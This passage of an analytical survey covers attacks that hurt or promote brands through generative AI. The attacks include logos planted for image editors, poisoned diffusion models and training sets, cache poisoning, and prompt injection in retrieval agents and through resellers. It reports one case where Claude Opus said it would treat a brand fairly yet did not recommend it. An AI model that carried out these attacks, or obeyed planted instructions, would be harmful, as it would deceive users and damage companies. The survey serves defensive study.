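People also noticed the background first, but then squinted or moved back. The models received one fixed picture, so they couldn't do this. When the researchers added several blurred and shrunken copies, the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rose from 13.0% to 84.0%. This suggests that an operator can get much better results from an existing model by changing its input, at least for letters and digits. The test doesn't cover models that can edit a picture while working on an answer, or the newer models released since.

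### Is it injection?

In *Hate in Plain Sight*, the person who makes the image chooses the symbol, supplies it as a guide image and runs the model. This is misuse rather than prompt injection because no one overrides anyone else's instructions. The same would be true if a client asked for the word "loser" in their own logo. Qu and colleagues also cite real cases of misuse, in which people spread antisemitic and neo-Nazi symbols online in such images.

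It becomes indirect injection when somebody else supplies the pattern without the user's knowledge. A designer might download a template for forest posters whose guide image contains a faint symbol, or upload a reference photo that a stranger has altered. A third-party service could also add a pattern between the designer's request and the image model. In each case the designer has asked only for a forest, and the outsider's pattern determines where the light and dark areas go. Damianakis and Psounis would exclude these cases because the pattern contains no readable instruction. But ControlNet treats a guide image as a command about composition, which makes the term more apt here than for an editing model that merely preserves a mark. (A related attack plants nearly invisible logos that a second model makes visible.)

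Qu and colleagues did not test or document such an attack, and their results don't show whether one has happened elsewhere. The results do suggest that it would be practical, because the same tools would produce the picture and an attacker who wrote the template could choose the strength that makes the symbol hardest to notice. An attacker who could only add a sentence to a client's brief couldn't use this method, because ControlNet needs the pattern as an image.

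The guide image is a better place for an operator to look than the finished poster because it often shows the symbol openly. Gemini 2 flagged nearly 90% of openly displayed symbols, compared with 4.3% of hidden ones. If a suspicious shape has already appeared, the operator can generate the scene again with the same prompt and settings but without the guide image. A shape that keeps appearing with the guide image and never without it almost certainly came from that image, though the designer may still have known it was there.

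## Logos planted in generated images

In May 2026, Sun, Hon and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada published *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, a study in which they planted logos in generated images. The logos are meant to be too faint for anyone to see, whereas a viewer can usually find the hidden symbol in a ControlNet illusion by stepping back. A logo becomes visible only when the user gives the picture to an editing model, which may draw it clearly on a new object.

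In one example, a user asks a free image service for a picture of a dog. The service returns a normal-looking dog with a very faint Mercedes-Benz star in the dark background. The user then asks a different, trusted service to show the dog driving a car, and the car in the new image has a Mercedes star on it, although neither request mentioned a brand. The user has little reason to suspect the free service, because its picture looked clean and the logo appeared in the other company's output.

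### A difference of two

A digital picture normally stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. To plant a logo, the attacker changes these numbers by a small fixed amount in every pixel inside the logo's outline. Sun and colleagues call this amount the injection strength and mostly used 2. On a grey wall with a value of 120, for example, the logo would have a value of 122.

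The researchers checked visibility with a formula for the just noticeable difference, the smallest change an average viewer can perceive under given conditions. By this measure, all the logos were invisible at strengths 1 and 2, some were visible at 3, and all were visible from 4 upwards. The researchers did not show the pictures to anyone, so the invisibility is an estimate. The estimate is believable for a change of less than 1% of the range, but a designer who raises the picture's contrast might still see the logo.

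An editing model receives the exact numbers, so even a difference of 2 is preserved. According to Sun and colleagues, many editors regenerate the whole picture even for a minor request, so they process every part of the source. They suggest that the editor then treats the faint pattern as something the user wants. This is an interpretation, since the researchers could see the commercial editors' outputs but not their inner workings.

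### Why a plain background helps

The researchers used FLUX to make two sets of pictures from the same 100 prompts, one with large, plain backgrounds and the other with whatever backgrounds FLUX produced. They planted a Mercedes logo at strength 2 in every picture and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to add a car. The logo appeared on the car much more often when the background was plain.

To measure how plain a picture was, they used Shannon entropy, which depends on how evenly the pixels are spread over different colours:

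H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with colour i. A picture in a single colour has an entropy of 0, and one with eight equally common colours has an entropy of 3. Gemini rarely drew the logo when the entropy was above 3.

In the forest poster with the hidden L, a logo that differs by 2 would be lost, because the leaves still varied by 10 even after the averaging that revealed the letter. On a blank wall almost nothing else varies, so a difference of 2 may be the only pattern.

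Entropy is only a rough guide to which pictures are at risk, because it counts colours and ignores how they are arranged. A smooth sunset with hundreds of shades has high entropy, while a two-colour checkerboard has an entropy of 1. Operators would probably find vulnerable pictures more reliably by looking for large smooth areas.

### Why the edit has to suit the logo

In a second test, the researchers kept the Mercedes logo and the plain backgrounds but varied the object they asked Gemini to add: a car, a bag, a laptop, a burger, a flower or a mountain. The logo appeared on 45% of the cars and 4% of the bags. It generally appeared more often when CLIP's numerical representations of the edit request and the logo were closer together.

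A likely reason is that a request for "a car" doesn't name a brand. The editor has to draw some kind of grille and badge, and a faint star in the picture can influence which one it draws. A bag doesn't normally carry a car maker's badge, so the editor has no such choice to make.

This makes the attack harder to notice, because a Mercedes star on a car looks ordinary. It also limits the attacker, who has to guess what object the user will add later.

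### The hostile service

The attacker in the main test runs a cheap or free image service. When a user sends a prompt, the service adds a request for a sparse composition with a large plain background. It generates the picture with FLUX.1-dev, shifts the colours inside the logo's outline by 2 and returns the result. The attacker doesn't need access to the editing model or to know which one the user will choose.

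Sun and colleagues tested six logos: Apple, Mercedes-Benz, Chanel, McDonald's and two designs of their own, a flower and Mount Fuji. They took their prompts from HQ-Edit, a dataset that pairs each prompt for a new picture with a request to edit it. For each logo, they used a language model to find pairs whose edit suited the logo, then picked 100 at random. Qwen3-VL 30B judged whether the logo was visible on the relevant object after the edit.

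The logo appeared in 52.3% of the pictures edited with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 36.5% of those edited with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, an average of 44.4%. Without the attack, the same logos appeared in 2.7% of edited pictures.

The logos of the four real brands worked better than the two invented designs, probably because the editors had already learned which products those brands appear on. Stronger and larger logos also worked better, but the attacker can't raise the strength much because the logos became visible to people at a strength of 4.

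Neither 52.3% nor 36.5% is a rate for ordinary use, because the researchers had selected every prompt pair for its relevance to the logo. A rough estimate for ordinary use would be:

rate in ordinary use ≈ share of edits that suit the logo × success rate for those edits

If one edit in 20 added a car, and the hidden star had no effect on the other 19, a Mercedes logo would appear in about 2.6% of pictures edited with Gemini (0.05 × 52.3%). The real share depends on the brand and on what edits the service's customers make. An attacker could raise that share by choosing a logo to fit the first prompt, since someone who asks for a city street is more likely to add a car than a burger.

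The plain background could also drive away some of the attacker's customers. CLIP scores fell only slightly under the attack, so the pictures still matched their prompts. But CLIP doesn't measure whether someone who wanted a busy market scene will accept a few stalls in the corner of an empty square.

A faint logo on a downloaded photo is a borderline case of prompt injection. This experiment strengthens the argument for calling it prompt injection, because the image editor draws the logo on a new object instead of just preserving the original mark.

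### The tampered model

A cautious user might avoid free services and run a downloaded model instead. In the second attack, the attacker has tampered with that model so that it generates images containing the logo, and nobody changes the user's prompt or edits the finished picture.

Training a model to do this is difficult. Leaving out a logo that differs from the background by 2 is a tiny error, so training does little to correct it. If the attacker gives the logo more weight, the model tends to draw it visibly. Diffusion models also tend to fill a picture with colour and texture, which would obscure such a faint logo.

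Sun and colleagues therefore used LoRA to train a separate copy of FLUX.1-dev for each logo, in two stages. The training pictures came from 1,000 prompts written by real users, with background colours varied at random. In the first stage, the model learned to leave a large plain area and keep its subject small. In the second, it learned the logo's shape from an exaggerated training signal. The researchers reduced this signal step by step until the target was the faint logo.

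The table compares the two attacks. The figures for the tampered model cover only pictures in which it had planted the logo. In the last column, an attack succeeds only if the logo was also invisible before the edit, according to the formula used earlier.

| Editing model | Hostile service | Tampered model, any planted logo | Tampered model, logo invisible at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3% | 44.2% | 31.2% |
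| GPT Image 1.5 | 36.5% | 43.2% | 33.2% |

The last column averages 32.2%, which Sun and colleagues give in their abstract as the attack's success rate. The rate for all pictures from the tampered model would be this figure multiplied by the share in which the model plants the logo at all. If that share were 80%, for example, the overall rate would be about 26%. They report that the share was substantial for every logo and lowest for Chanel, whose crossing lines are hard to learn. These tests also used the prompt pairs selected for relevance, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower still.

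GPT Image 1.5 seems more vulnerable to the tampered model than to the hostile service, but the comparison is uneven because the planted logo was strong enough for a person to notice in about a quarter of the successful attacks on it with the tampered model, and stronger logos are easier for an editor to pick up. Gemini drew the tampered model's Mercedes logo in only 15% of cases, perhaps because the tampered model had blurred the star's edges.

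Both editors were recent when the researchers tested them, though OpenAI has since released newer image models. The study used only logos and harmless designs as payloads, so it doesn't show whether an editor would also make a faint hate symbol clearly visible. The editor's safety training might prevent that, and a hate symbol has no obvious product to appear on.

### Repainting the background

Sun and colleagues propose repainting the smooth background of a picture before it reaches the user's editor, without trying to identify the logo. A segmentation model, which divides a picture into regions, finds the background, and a second model repaints it from a general instruction to clean it up. The operator of an editing service could add this step without changing the editor.

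The reported success rates were 87.4% against the hostile service and 92.3% against the tampered model. With the hostile service's logos at a strength of 10 instead of 2, the rate was 81.4%.

These percentages overstate the remedy's effect, because the judge model counted a success whenever it found no logo in the picture "after mitigation", and many attacked pictures show no logo even without the remedy. With Gemini as the editor, the hostile service's logo did not appear in 47.7% of pictures, so a remedy that did nothing would have scored the same.

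A better measure is how many of the logos the remedy prevented. If the researchers used Gemini, their default editor, the share of pictures with a logo fell from 52.3% to 12.6%, a reduction of about three quarters. For the tampered model, it fell from 44.2% to 7.7%, about five sixths, if the test covered only pictures with a planted logo. These reductions are useful, but 12.6% is still well above the 2.7% that appeared without any attack.

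This calculation assumes that the judge looked at the pictures after the edit, which the paper doesn't plainly state. This reading is more likely because the remedy did worst on the Apple logo, and the researchers attribute this to the model's ability to draw that logo without a hint. The model could have drawn it only in an edited picture. If the judge looked before the edit, the figures would mean very little, since it might have missed a logo of strength 2 whether or not anyone had repainted the background.

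Repainting also changes a part of the picture that the user may care about. CLIP scores, which measure how well a picture matches its prompt, stayed close to their earlier values for most logos, but they would hardly change if a client's exact shade of blue became a similar one. The repainting might also damage an invisible provenance mark. An attacker who knew about the remedy could move the logo onto the subject of the picture, such as a plain white shirt, which the remedy is designed to leave alone. The study reports no test of this.

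Looking for the logo first might be simpler. Sun and colleagues decided against having a multimodal model inspect every picture because of the cost, citing prices of $2.50 per million tokens for GPT-5.4 and $8 for GPT Image 1.5. Those prices alone don't show whether inspection would be too expensive, because the total also depends on how many tokens each model uses. A contrast adjustment would cost almost nothing. If the pixel values on a wall run from 118 to 124, stretching them to the full range of 0 to 255 turns a difference of 2 into an easily visible difference of 85. The adjustment would also exaggerate harmless patterns, such as the marks left by image compression, so an operator would have to measure its false alarms before relying on it.

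### Silent Branding

An attacker can also teach a model to draw a visible logo, so that no editing step is needed. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Silent Branding Attack* by altering pictures that someone else uses for training. This is data poisoning and involves no injected instruction.

The attack relies on the tendency of diffusion models to reproduce an object that recurs in their training images, even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The researchers trained a model on pictures that all contained the same toy, in different places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The model then kept drawing the toy for unrelated prompts. Since no word in the captions accounted for the toy, the model had probably learned it as a feature of pictures in general.

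To do the same with a logo, the attacker has to add it to hundreds of pictures without making them look altered. Jang and colleagues automated this in three stages, using SDXL as their tool:

1. They train SDXL on a few pictures of the logo until it can draw the logo reliably.
2. They add a little noise to an ordinary picture and have SDXL clean it up with a prompt that says the logo is on something in the scene. After several rounds, the logo emerges where it fits best, such as on a mug or a jacket. A detector finds that spot.
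3. They return to the original picture and redraw only that spot, matching the style of the rest. They repeat this until the detector recognises the logo, then zoom in to correct its details.

The attacker publishes the altered pictures as a training set, and any model trained on them draws the logo.

To test whether people would notice, the researchers mixed 25 altered pictures with 25 originals and asked participants whether each was suitable for training. Participants rejected 0.52% to 1.50% of the pictures in each group, and they rejected altered and original ones at almost the same rate. They easily spotted logos that the researchers had pasted on at random. GPT-4o also had trouble telling the altered pictures from the originals.

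The team then trained SDXL on two sets of pictures, one from the image generator Midjourney and one of tarot cards. After training, they generated 100 images from varied prompts and counted how many contained the logo. The table gives averages for eight invented logos.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Midjourney set | Tarot set |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.50% | 14.25% |
| 50% | 25.63% | 21.25% |
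| 100% | 45.00% | 39.68% |

At these rates, an attacker who adds a few pictures to someone else's collection would achieve little. The attack suits someone who publishes a training set and can alter all of it. SDXL dates from 2023, so its rates are historical, but FLUX also learned the logos. When every training picture was altered, its rates were 23.88% on the Midjourney set and 33.88% on the tarot set.

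An attacker who ties the logo to a particular word needs to alter far fewer pictures. When 5% of the training pictures were altered and the logo appeared only on backpacks, the model drew it in 48.5% of backpack pictures. With 1% altered, the rate was 8.5%. This is probably the more realistic version of the attack for a rival who wants a logo on one type of product, and it resembles the finding that a hidden Mercedes star needs a car.

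The trained model shows few other signs of tampering. Its pictures matched their prompts about as well as those from a model trained on clean data, with CLIP scores of 0.313 and 0.314. The logo can also spread to other models trained on these pictures. When the researchers trained a second model on pictures from the first, the share of pictures containing the logo fell from 51% to 43%, and the share containing a weaker logo fell from 18% to 7%.

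The best check Jang and colleagues found was to show GPT-4o several training pictures together and ask about repeated patterns. A small badge on one jacket looks normal, but it becomes suspicious when it also appears on a mug and a shop window. They didn't develop this check into a full filter because comparing pictures in groups takes a lot of computing.

Sun and colleagues tried the Silent Branding method as another way to build their tampered model. It planted only the Apple and McDonald's logos, and did so rarely and always visibly. This is weak evidence against the method, because Jang and colleagues designed it to produce visible logos. Silent Branding also works badly on smooth scenes such as snowfields, where a visible logo stands out, whereas the faint logos of the Waterloo study need smooth areas to survive.

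### Logos left in a shared cache

An image service can also pass a logo from one customer to another through its own storage. Sun, Jie and Liu (2025), in *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, studied a technique that services can use to save computing time. (Desen Sun and Sihang Liu also worked on the faint-logo study.)

An approximate cache stores half-finished pictures because similar prompts, such as "a red fox in snow" and "a fox in a snowy wood", have similar early denoising steps. When a new prompt arrives, the service uses CLIP to compare it with the stored prompts. If the closest match has a similarity above a threshold, such as 0.65, the service starts from that prompt's half-finished picture and skips up to half of the steps. Otherwise it starts from noise and stores the new intermediate results.

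The early steps fix the layout, so a half-finished picture with a logo in it can lead to a finished picture with a logo, even if the second customer's prompt never mentioned one. An attacker who can only type prompts could exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker sends many prompts and times the replies. With FLUX on a fast graphics processor, skipping a tenth of the steps saved 0.92 seconds, enough to reveal that a prompt had matched something in the cache.
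2. Pictures that start from the same stored result have similar layouts. The attacker groups them and uses each group to reconstruct roughly what the earlier customer had typed.
3. A small model works a description of the logo into the reconstructed prompt while keeping the result as close as possible to the original.
4. The attacker submits the new prompt repeatedly until the service stores it. This may have to wait until the service deletes the original entry, because the new prompt would otherwise match that entry and the service would store nothing.

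The reconstruction matters because a prompt about a logo alone would rarely match what other customers ask for. In step 3, the model adjusts the prompt's position in CLIP's space to minimise:

loss = (1 − similarity to the original prompt)² + (1 − similarity to the logo)²

The researchers tested this on their own copy of NIRVANA, a caching system from Adobe, not on a live service. They planted 50 prompts for each of six logos, then replayed prompts that real people had written, a million from the DiffusionDB collection and fewer from Lexica, another collection. A match means that image generation for a customer's prompt started from a planted entry.

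| Generator and prompts | Matches | Pictures with the logo | Share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, DiffusionDB | 3,646 | 2,104 | 58% |
| FLUX, Lexica | 1,226 | 863 | 70% |
| SD3, DiffusionDB | 4,931 | 1,360 | 28% |
| SD3, Lexica | 838 | 180 | 21% |

A customer who hit a planted entry on FLUX was more likely than not to receive the logo. But few customers hit one, and the 2,104 affected pictures were at most 0.21% of the million DiffusionDB prompts. The risk to a single designer would be small, but a large service might send out thousands of pictures with somebody's logo on them.

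Step 3 increased the number of matches for FLUX on DiffusionDB to 3,646, from 2,624 when the researchers simply inserted the logo's name into the stolen prompts. The share of matches that showed the logo was about the same (60%). SD3's results were weaker because it often failed to draw a logo even when the prompt named one.

The attack would be hard to carry out unnoticed. Reconstructing one prompt took a median of 4,385 attempts, or 874 in the most productive rounds, so 50 prompts could require about 44,000 to 220,000 requests. Sun, Jie and Liu suggest that services watch for such large numbers of requests, choose at random among several suitable cache entries, and filter logos out of the cache. They don't report how well any of these measures works. A logo filter would also hinder customers who want their own logo in a picture. Keeping a separate cache for each customer would prevent this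 attack entirely but lose most of the savings from sharing.

This attack exploits a fault in how the service reuses one customer's work for another. The attacker types prompts, but this isn't prompt injection as defined at the start, because the model follows those prompts correctly and none of the attacker's text reaches the victim's session. No one has tampered with the training data or model files either, so a check on the victim's prompt or on the model would find nothing wrong.

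### Distorted logos

An attacker might also want to spoil a logo that belongs in the image, for instance by bending a letter or leaving out part of a symbol. This kind of brand sabotage is hard to prove because image generators garble logos even without an attack.

*Mirror in the Model* (2025) describes a system for making advertising banners and reports a case in which a wrong logo appeared without any attack. The system receives the client's logo as an input, yet one finished banner contained a different logo. The researchers considered such a banner unusable, so they cleared that area and inserted the original logo file.

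Two searches of research preprints found no study that measures deliberate distortion of logos in generated images. News reports may describe individual cases, but a single garbled logo can't show that someone distorted it deliberately when the same tool sometimes garbles logos by accident.

To show that something had caused the distortion, a tester would need to know how often the tool distorts logos without it. The tester could generate the same design many times with the suspicious brief or reference image and many times without it, then compare how often the logo comes out wrong. Suppose a tool distorts 30 of 100 logos without the suspicious file and 45 of 100 with it. The difference of 15 percentage points is a little over twice its standard error of 6.8 points, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the file matters. With only 20 images in each group, the same difference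 would be about one standard error and could easily be chance.

*LogoSticker* (2024), a study of how to teach generators new logos, tested 20 logos in 20 settings each, with five pictures per setting. It used CLIP and DINO, another model that turns pictures into numbers, to score how closely each generated logo resembled the real one. The average score might barely change if a single letter were wrong, which may be all that a saboteur wants, so a tester should also look at the errors themselves. Accidental errors usually differ from one picture to the next, so the same wrong letter in every picture made with the suspicious file, and in none made without it, would be much stronger evidence of sabotage than a lower average score.

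Identifying planted logos also requires a baseline for how often generators add logos without an attack. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025) reports that generators often reproduce trademarked logos and designs without authorisation, and that the problem grows as the models improve. People can also recognise a brand without a logo, from the grille of a BMW or the outline of a Coca-Cola bottle. A logo detector would miss these, so the researchers had a vision-language model answer specific questions about each image.

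The banner system inserts the client's original logo file at the end. This corrects a distorted logo, whether an attack or an ordinary error caused it, but does not remove a rival's logo elsewhere in the picture.

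## Brand sabotage in generated text

Generated text can harm a brand in four main ways, shown here with an invented lemonade maker called Fernhill:

- Insult: a slogan tool writes that Fernhill tastes of dishwater.
- False association: a chatbot connects Fernhill with a food-poisoning scandal that never happened.
- Unwanted promotion: the recipe assistant on Fernhill's own website recommends a rival's lemonade.
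- Disappearance: a shopping assistant that would normally recommend Fernhill leaves it out.

People quickly notice an insult, as they did when DPD's chatbot swore, and they can check a false claim. A brand's omission is harder to notice because the answer still looks normal. Promoting one brand often means leaving out another, since a list of two or three products can't include them all.

### Answers built from fetched pages

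The injected instructions are usually in a document that the model reads while answering. In retrieval, software turns the user's question and stored documents into vectors, finds the passages closest to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model bases its answer on them. A chatbot with web search does much the same with pages from a search engine, so anyone who can edit one of those pages may be able to influence the answer.

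*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. Three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, were tested on 176 questions across 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they fetched came from sites where the public can post, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. OmniThink fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. One comment on a popular page can therefore influence the answers to many questions, so an attacker doesn't need to guess a user's exact question.

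In one test, the researchers added a 12-word recommendation for an invented Mexican restaurant to the search snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin, Texas. Co-STORM's report then called the restaurant highly recommended and cited the thread. The researchers changed the search results before the agent received them, so they put nothing false online.

Across topics, adding as few as 13 words to one page's snippet got the invented name into 38% to 51% of reports when the altered snippet reached the agent. It did so in 57% to 76% of runs. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends of these ranges gives a rough overall rate of 22% to 39%. The researchers could not run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's research agents without planting false text on the live web.

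An older experiment shows that promoting one product can displace a rival. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, listed invented cameras on their own website and asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot, to recommend one from that site. Without an attack, it always recommended both of two similar cameras. When one listing contained a hidden instruction, the chatbot recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. The promoted camera had already appeared every time, so the attack worked by removing its competitor from the recommendations. In a separate test against real cameras from brands such as Nikon, a hidden instruction raised an invented camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%.

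### The Injection Paradox

Injecting an instruction to promote a product can also backfire. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) found that two of Anthropic's Claude models became less likely to recommend a product when a document instructed them to recommend it.

Paeng, an independent researcher, collected 40 Korean-language reviews and product pages about wireless earbuds. The main target was the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, a little-known product with good specifications and four documents in the collection. In each trial, the model received all 40 documents and a request to recommend earbuds, and had to name its top two. Paeng altered one Edifier review, which was 2.5% of the collection, in three ways:

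- Persuasion: emotional praise, claims to be up to date and an unfounded number-one ranking, with no instruction to the model.
- Instruction: an order to recommend the product, repeated in three places, which made the review about 10% longer.
- Combined: the instruction and the persuasion, plus a clickbait opening and enough extra text to triple the review's length.

The table shows how often the Edifier earbuds appeared in the top two. Each result is based on 100 trials for the first two models and 50 for the others.

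| Model | Unaltered | Persuasion | Instruction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

Three GPT-5 models responded in the same direction as GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024. Their rates rose from 24–44% with the unaltered review to 90–100% with the combined version.

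Neither Sonnet nor Opus refused in any of these trials. They filled the top two places with other brands. When Opus read the combined version, these were mostly Apple, Samsung and Sony. A shopper would have seen an ordinary list of well-known earbuds.

One explanation is that the models ignored the altered review, leaving Edifier with less support. To test this, Paeng replaced that review with one for a Sennheiser product and kept the other three Edifier documents. Opus recommended Edifier in 28% of these trials, compared with none when the combined version of the altered review was present. The altered review therefore hurt Edifier more than replacing it with a Sennheiser review did.

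The evidence for this is weaker for Sonnet. It recommended Edifier in 8% of trials both without the review and with the instruction version, as we would expect if it had ignored the review. With the combined version, the rate was 2%, but that is one recommendation in 50 trials instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance.

Paeng repeated the combined test with Apple's AirPods Pro 3 and Samsung's Galaxy Buds3 Pro, altering one document for each. The table gives the rates before and after the alterations.

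| Promoted brand | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edifier | 14% → 48% | 26% → 2% | 54% → 0% |
| Apple | 90% → 99% | 76% → 62% | 76% → 42% |
| Samsung Galaxy | 69% → 93% | 28% → 40% | 34% → 20% |

The drops in Edifier's recommendation rate on Sonnet and Opus, and in Apple's on Opus, are too large to attribute to chance. The smaller drops for Apple on Sonnet and Galaxy on Opus could be due to chance, and Galaxy's rate on Sonnet rose. Haiku recommended all three brands more often. The paradox is therefore clearest on Opus and doesn't apply to every Claude model or every brand.

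### Why the whole brand might suffer

Paeng hypothesises that the model recognises the planted instruction as manipulation and then trusts the whole brand less, including in documents that nobody altered. One result counts against a more general loss of trust. When the instruction was in an Apple document, Edifier's recommendation rate did not change significantly on any of the three Claude models, even though its recommendations depended entirely on the documents.

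A simpler explanation that also fits is that the model avoids any product name that appears in a suspicious instruction, without forming anything like a judgement about the company. Paeng accepts that the experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

In another test, the model had to check each document for injections before ranking the products. Opus detected the instruction in all 50 trials and wrote in 96% of them that it would treat the brand fairly, but it recommended Edifier in only 4%. Detecting an injection is evidently not enough to undo its effect, and a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether the effect is gone.

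Giving the model criteria helped more than warning it about injections. Opus's rate, which had fallen from 54% to 8%, recovered to 36% when the system prompt told it to judge the earbuds on features such as battery life and price, and to 20% when the prompt told it to ignore injections.

Paeng attributes the paradox to safety training, but this is harder to establish. GPT models also go through safety training, yet they promoted the brand. Haiku belongs to the same family as Sonnet and Opus but showed no significant change from the instruction alone. The models also differ in size, training data and other respects, so comparing them can't isolate the training method as the cause.

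### Turning the effect on a rival

If an instruction to promote a brand makes a model drop that brand, an attacker could plant such an instruction in a document about a competitor. Paeng calls this a reverse attack. Search engines had a similar problem before chatbots. Nestaas and colleagues mention that someone could use banned tricks to promote a competitor, hoping the search engine would penalize it.

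Paeng did not run the reverse attack separately but inferred it from the Edifier results. The inference is reasonable for the part of the process tested, because the model receives the same text whether Edifier or an enemy wrote it. The attacker would not need access to Edifier's website, since the altered document was a blog review.

In the most striking result, Opus did not place Edifier in its top two recommendations in any of 50 trials after the combined version changed 2.5% of the documents. With the instruction alone, it still recommended Edifier in four of 50 trials. The 2.5% figure understates the change for the brand, because the altered review was one of only four Edifier documents.

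Opus recommended Edifier in none of the 50 trials, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 7.1%, so the true rate could be as high as about one in 14. Every trial used the same question and the same collection, so the result measures only how consistently Opus responds to those documents. More trials of this kind would narrow the interval, but they would not show whether the result applies to other situations, such as questions about hotels or headphones, or documents in English.

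Using a fixed collection also leaves retrieval untested. A live system might never fetch the planted review, or might fetch it along with 20 favourable ones. If it fetched the review for a third of questions and the instruction had its full effect each time, Edifier's overall rate on Opus would fall from 54% to 36%, a serious loss but far from a total one.

An attacker would also need to know which model the customer uses. On GPT-5.4, the same combined text raised Edifier's rate from 24% to 90%, so an attacker who guessed the wrong model would promote the rival they meant to harm.

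### One sentence and no instruction

An attacker can avoid this risk by leaving out the instruction. In *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026), Kriplani and Wang tested whether a single neutral mention of a brand in an ordinary article could carry it into a model's answers. ("GEO" stands for generative engine optimization, the practice of writing web pages so that AI systems will use them.)

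The researchers took 1,000 informational articles and invented 60 brands. For each article, language models chose a sentence, rewrote it to mention a brand once and checked that the new sentence did not sound like advertising. The rest of the article stayed the same. For example, a gardening article might mention an invented watering app in a sentence about dry soil. The researchers then asked questions that never named the brand, some based closely on the article and others on its general subject.

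For the article-based questions, the retrieval software put the passage with the brand among its top ten results 82.2% of the time when the brand came from the article's own field. For the broader questions, it did so 48.0% of the time. The table shows how often five models then mentioned or recommended such a brand.

| Model | Article-based, mentioned | Article-based, recommended | Broader, mentioned | Broader, recommended |
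|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 62.7% | 45.3% | 35.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.2% | 34.8% | 31.5% | 18.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | 53.5% | 33.2% | 25.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.4% | 32.4% | 27.5% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.6% | 29.2% | 23.5% | 13.7% |

GPT-5-mini mentioned brands from a different field somewhat less often, in 56.4% of answers to article-based questions and 29.5% of answers to broader ones.

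The figures for broader questions are more relevant to a real attacker, who would rarely know what a customer will ask. Even these probably overstate the effect on the open web, because the altered article competed with only 999 others and was certain to be in the collection. The recommendation rates are less reliable than the mention rates because they depend on classifications by GPT-5-mini, which was one of the models under test.

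Readers would probably not notice most of these insertions. Eight people rated 25 of the altered paragraphs and judged the text promotional in 31% of their ratings. The share was 57% for paragraphs that a model had altered in one step, without the planning and checking.

This is persuasion by content and not prompt injection, because the article contains no instruction. It could also be called injection, since an outsider has still changed the answer without the user's knowledge and the harm to a displaced rival is the same. But the distinction matters in practice, because a defence that stops models from obeying text in documents would not block an article like this. Kriplani and Wang make the same point about defences that separate instructions from data.

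Nestaas and colleagues found that a page with no explicit instruction could sometimes get a chatbot to favor a product just by greeting the chatbot by name and praising the product.

Paeng's results suggest that attackers may come to prefer persuasion as models get better at recognising instructions. On Sonnet, persuasion through false praise in a review raised Edifier's rate from 26% to 70%, while an instruction in the same review lowered it to 8%.

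Ordinary marketing can also remove a brand from an AI assistant's recommendations. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that a model gave no recommendations to brands with unoptimised marketing language once their competitors had optimised theirs. When every brand used optimised language, the model went back to recommending the best-known one. A company that disappears from an assistant's answers therefore can't assume that someone has attacked it.

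### Resellers, altered models and suggested prompts

An attacker can also alter messages between the user and the model. Many people buy access to commercial models through resellers, which forward the customer's request and return the answer. In *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (2025), Guo, Tang and Huang describe how a dishonest or hacked reseller could add advertisements to answers by inserting instructions and a list of promotional material before the customer's question. The provider receives everything as one message, and the customer sees only the answer.

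The researchers demonstrated this on Google's Gemini 2.5. With the added material, the model recommended an invented gambling site when asked about investing and a sponsor's pills when asked about losing weight. The researchers show six successful answers but give no success rate, so it is unclear how often the method works.

This is prompt injection, because the reseller's instructions override what the customer asked for. The reseller could also edit the answer after the model writes it, in which case the changes would not come from the model. The customer, or anyone who saw a screenshot, would have trouble telling which had happened. Guo and colleagues describe a scenario in which a reseller adds hate speech to an answer from ChatGPT and the public blames OpenAI, so the damage falls on the model provider's own brand.

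Their other method is data poisoning. They retrained three open models (LLaMA 3, Mistral 7B and Phi-3) on false and hateful answers, which took an hour on a consumer graphics card. The altered models reproduced almost 100% of the preset answers. A model can memorise a short list of answers, so this result doesn't show what the models would say to questions outside the list.

Guo and colleagues write that they first found such models in underground markets, where the models promoted gambling sites. They cite PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration of a model altered to spread fake news, so the claim needs better evidence.

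Earlier work showed that even the wording of a question can make a chatbot favour a brand. In *LLM Whisperer* (2025), Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues studied websites that offer ready-made chatbot prompts, known as prompt libraries, and services that suggest or improve prompts. In experiments from 2024, they replaced a few words in shopping questions with synonyms and kept the versions most likely to make the chatbot mention a chosen brand. This raised the chance of a mention by up to 78 percentage points. Participants in a user study could not distinguish the altered prompts from the originals. Here too, the prompt contains no instruction to promote the brand, and the user can see its full text.

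### Attempts in the wild

The best evidence that companies are trying to influence AI recommendations comes from Microsoft (2026). In a report of 10 February, its security researchers described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Many assistants accept a prompt inside a web link, so clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

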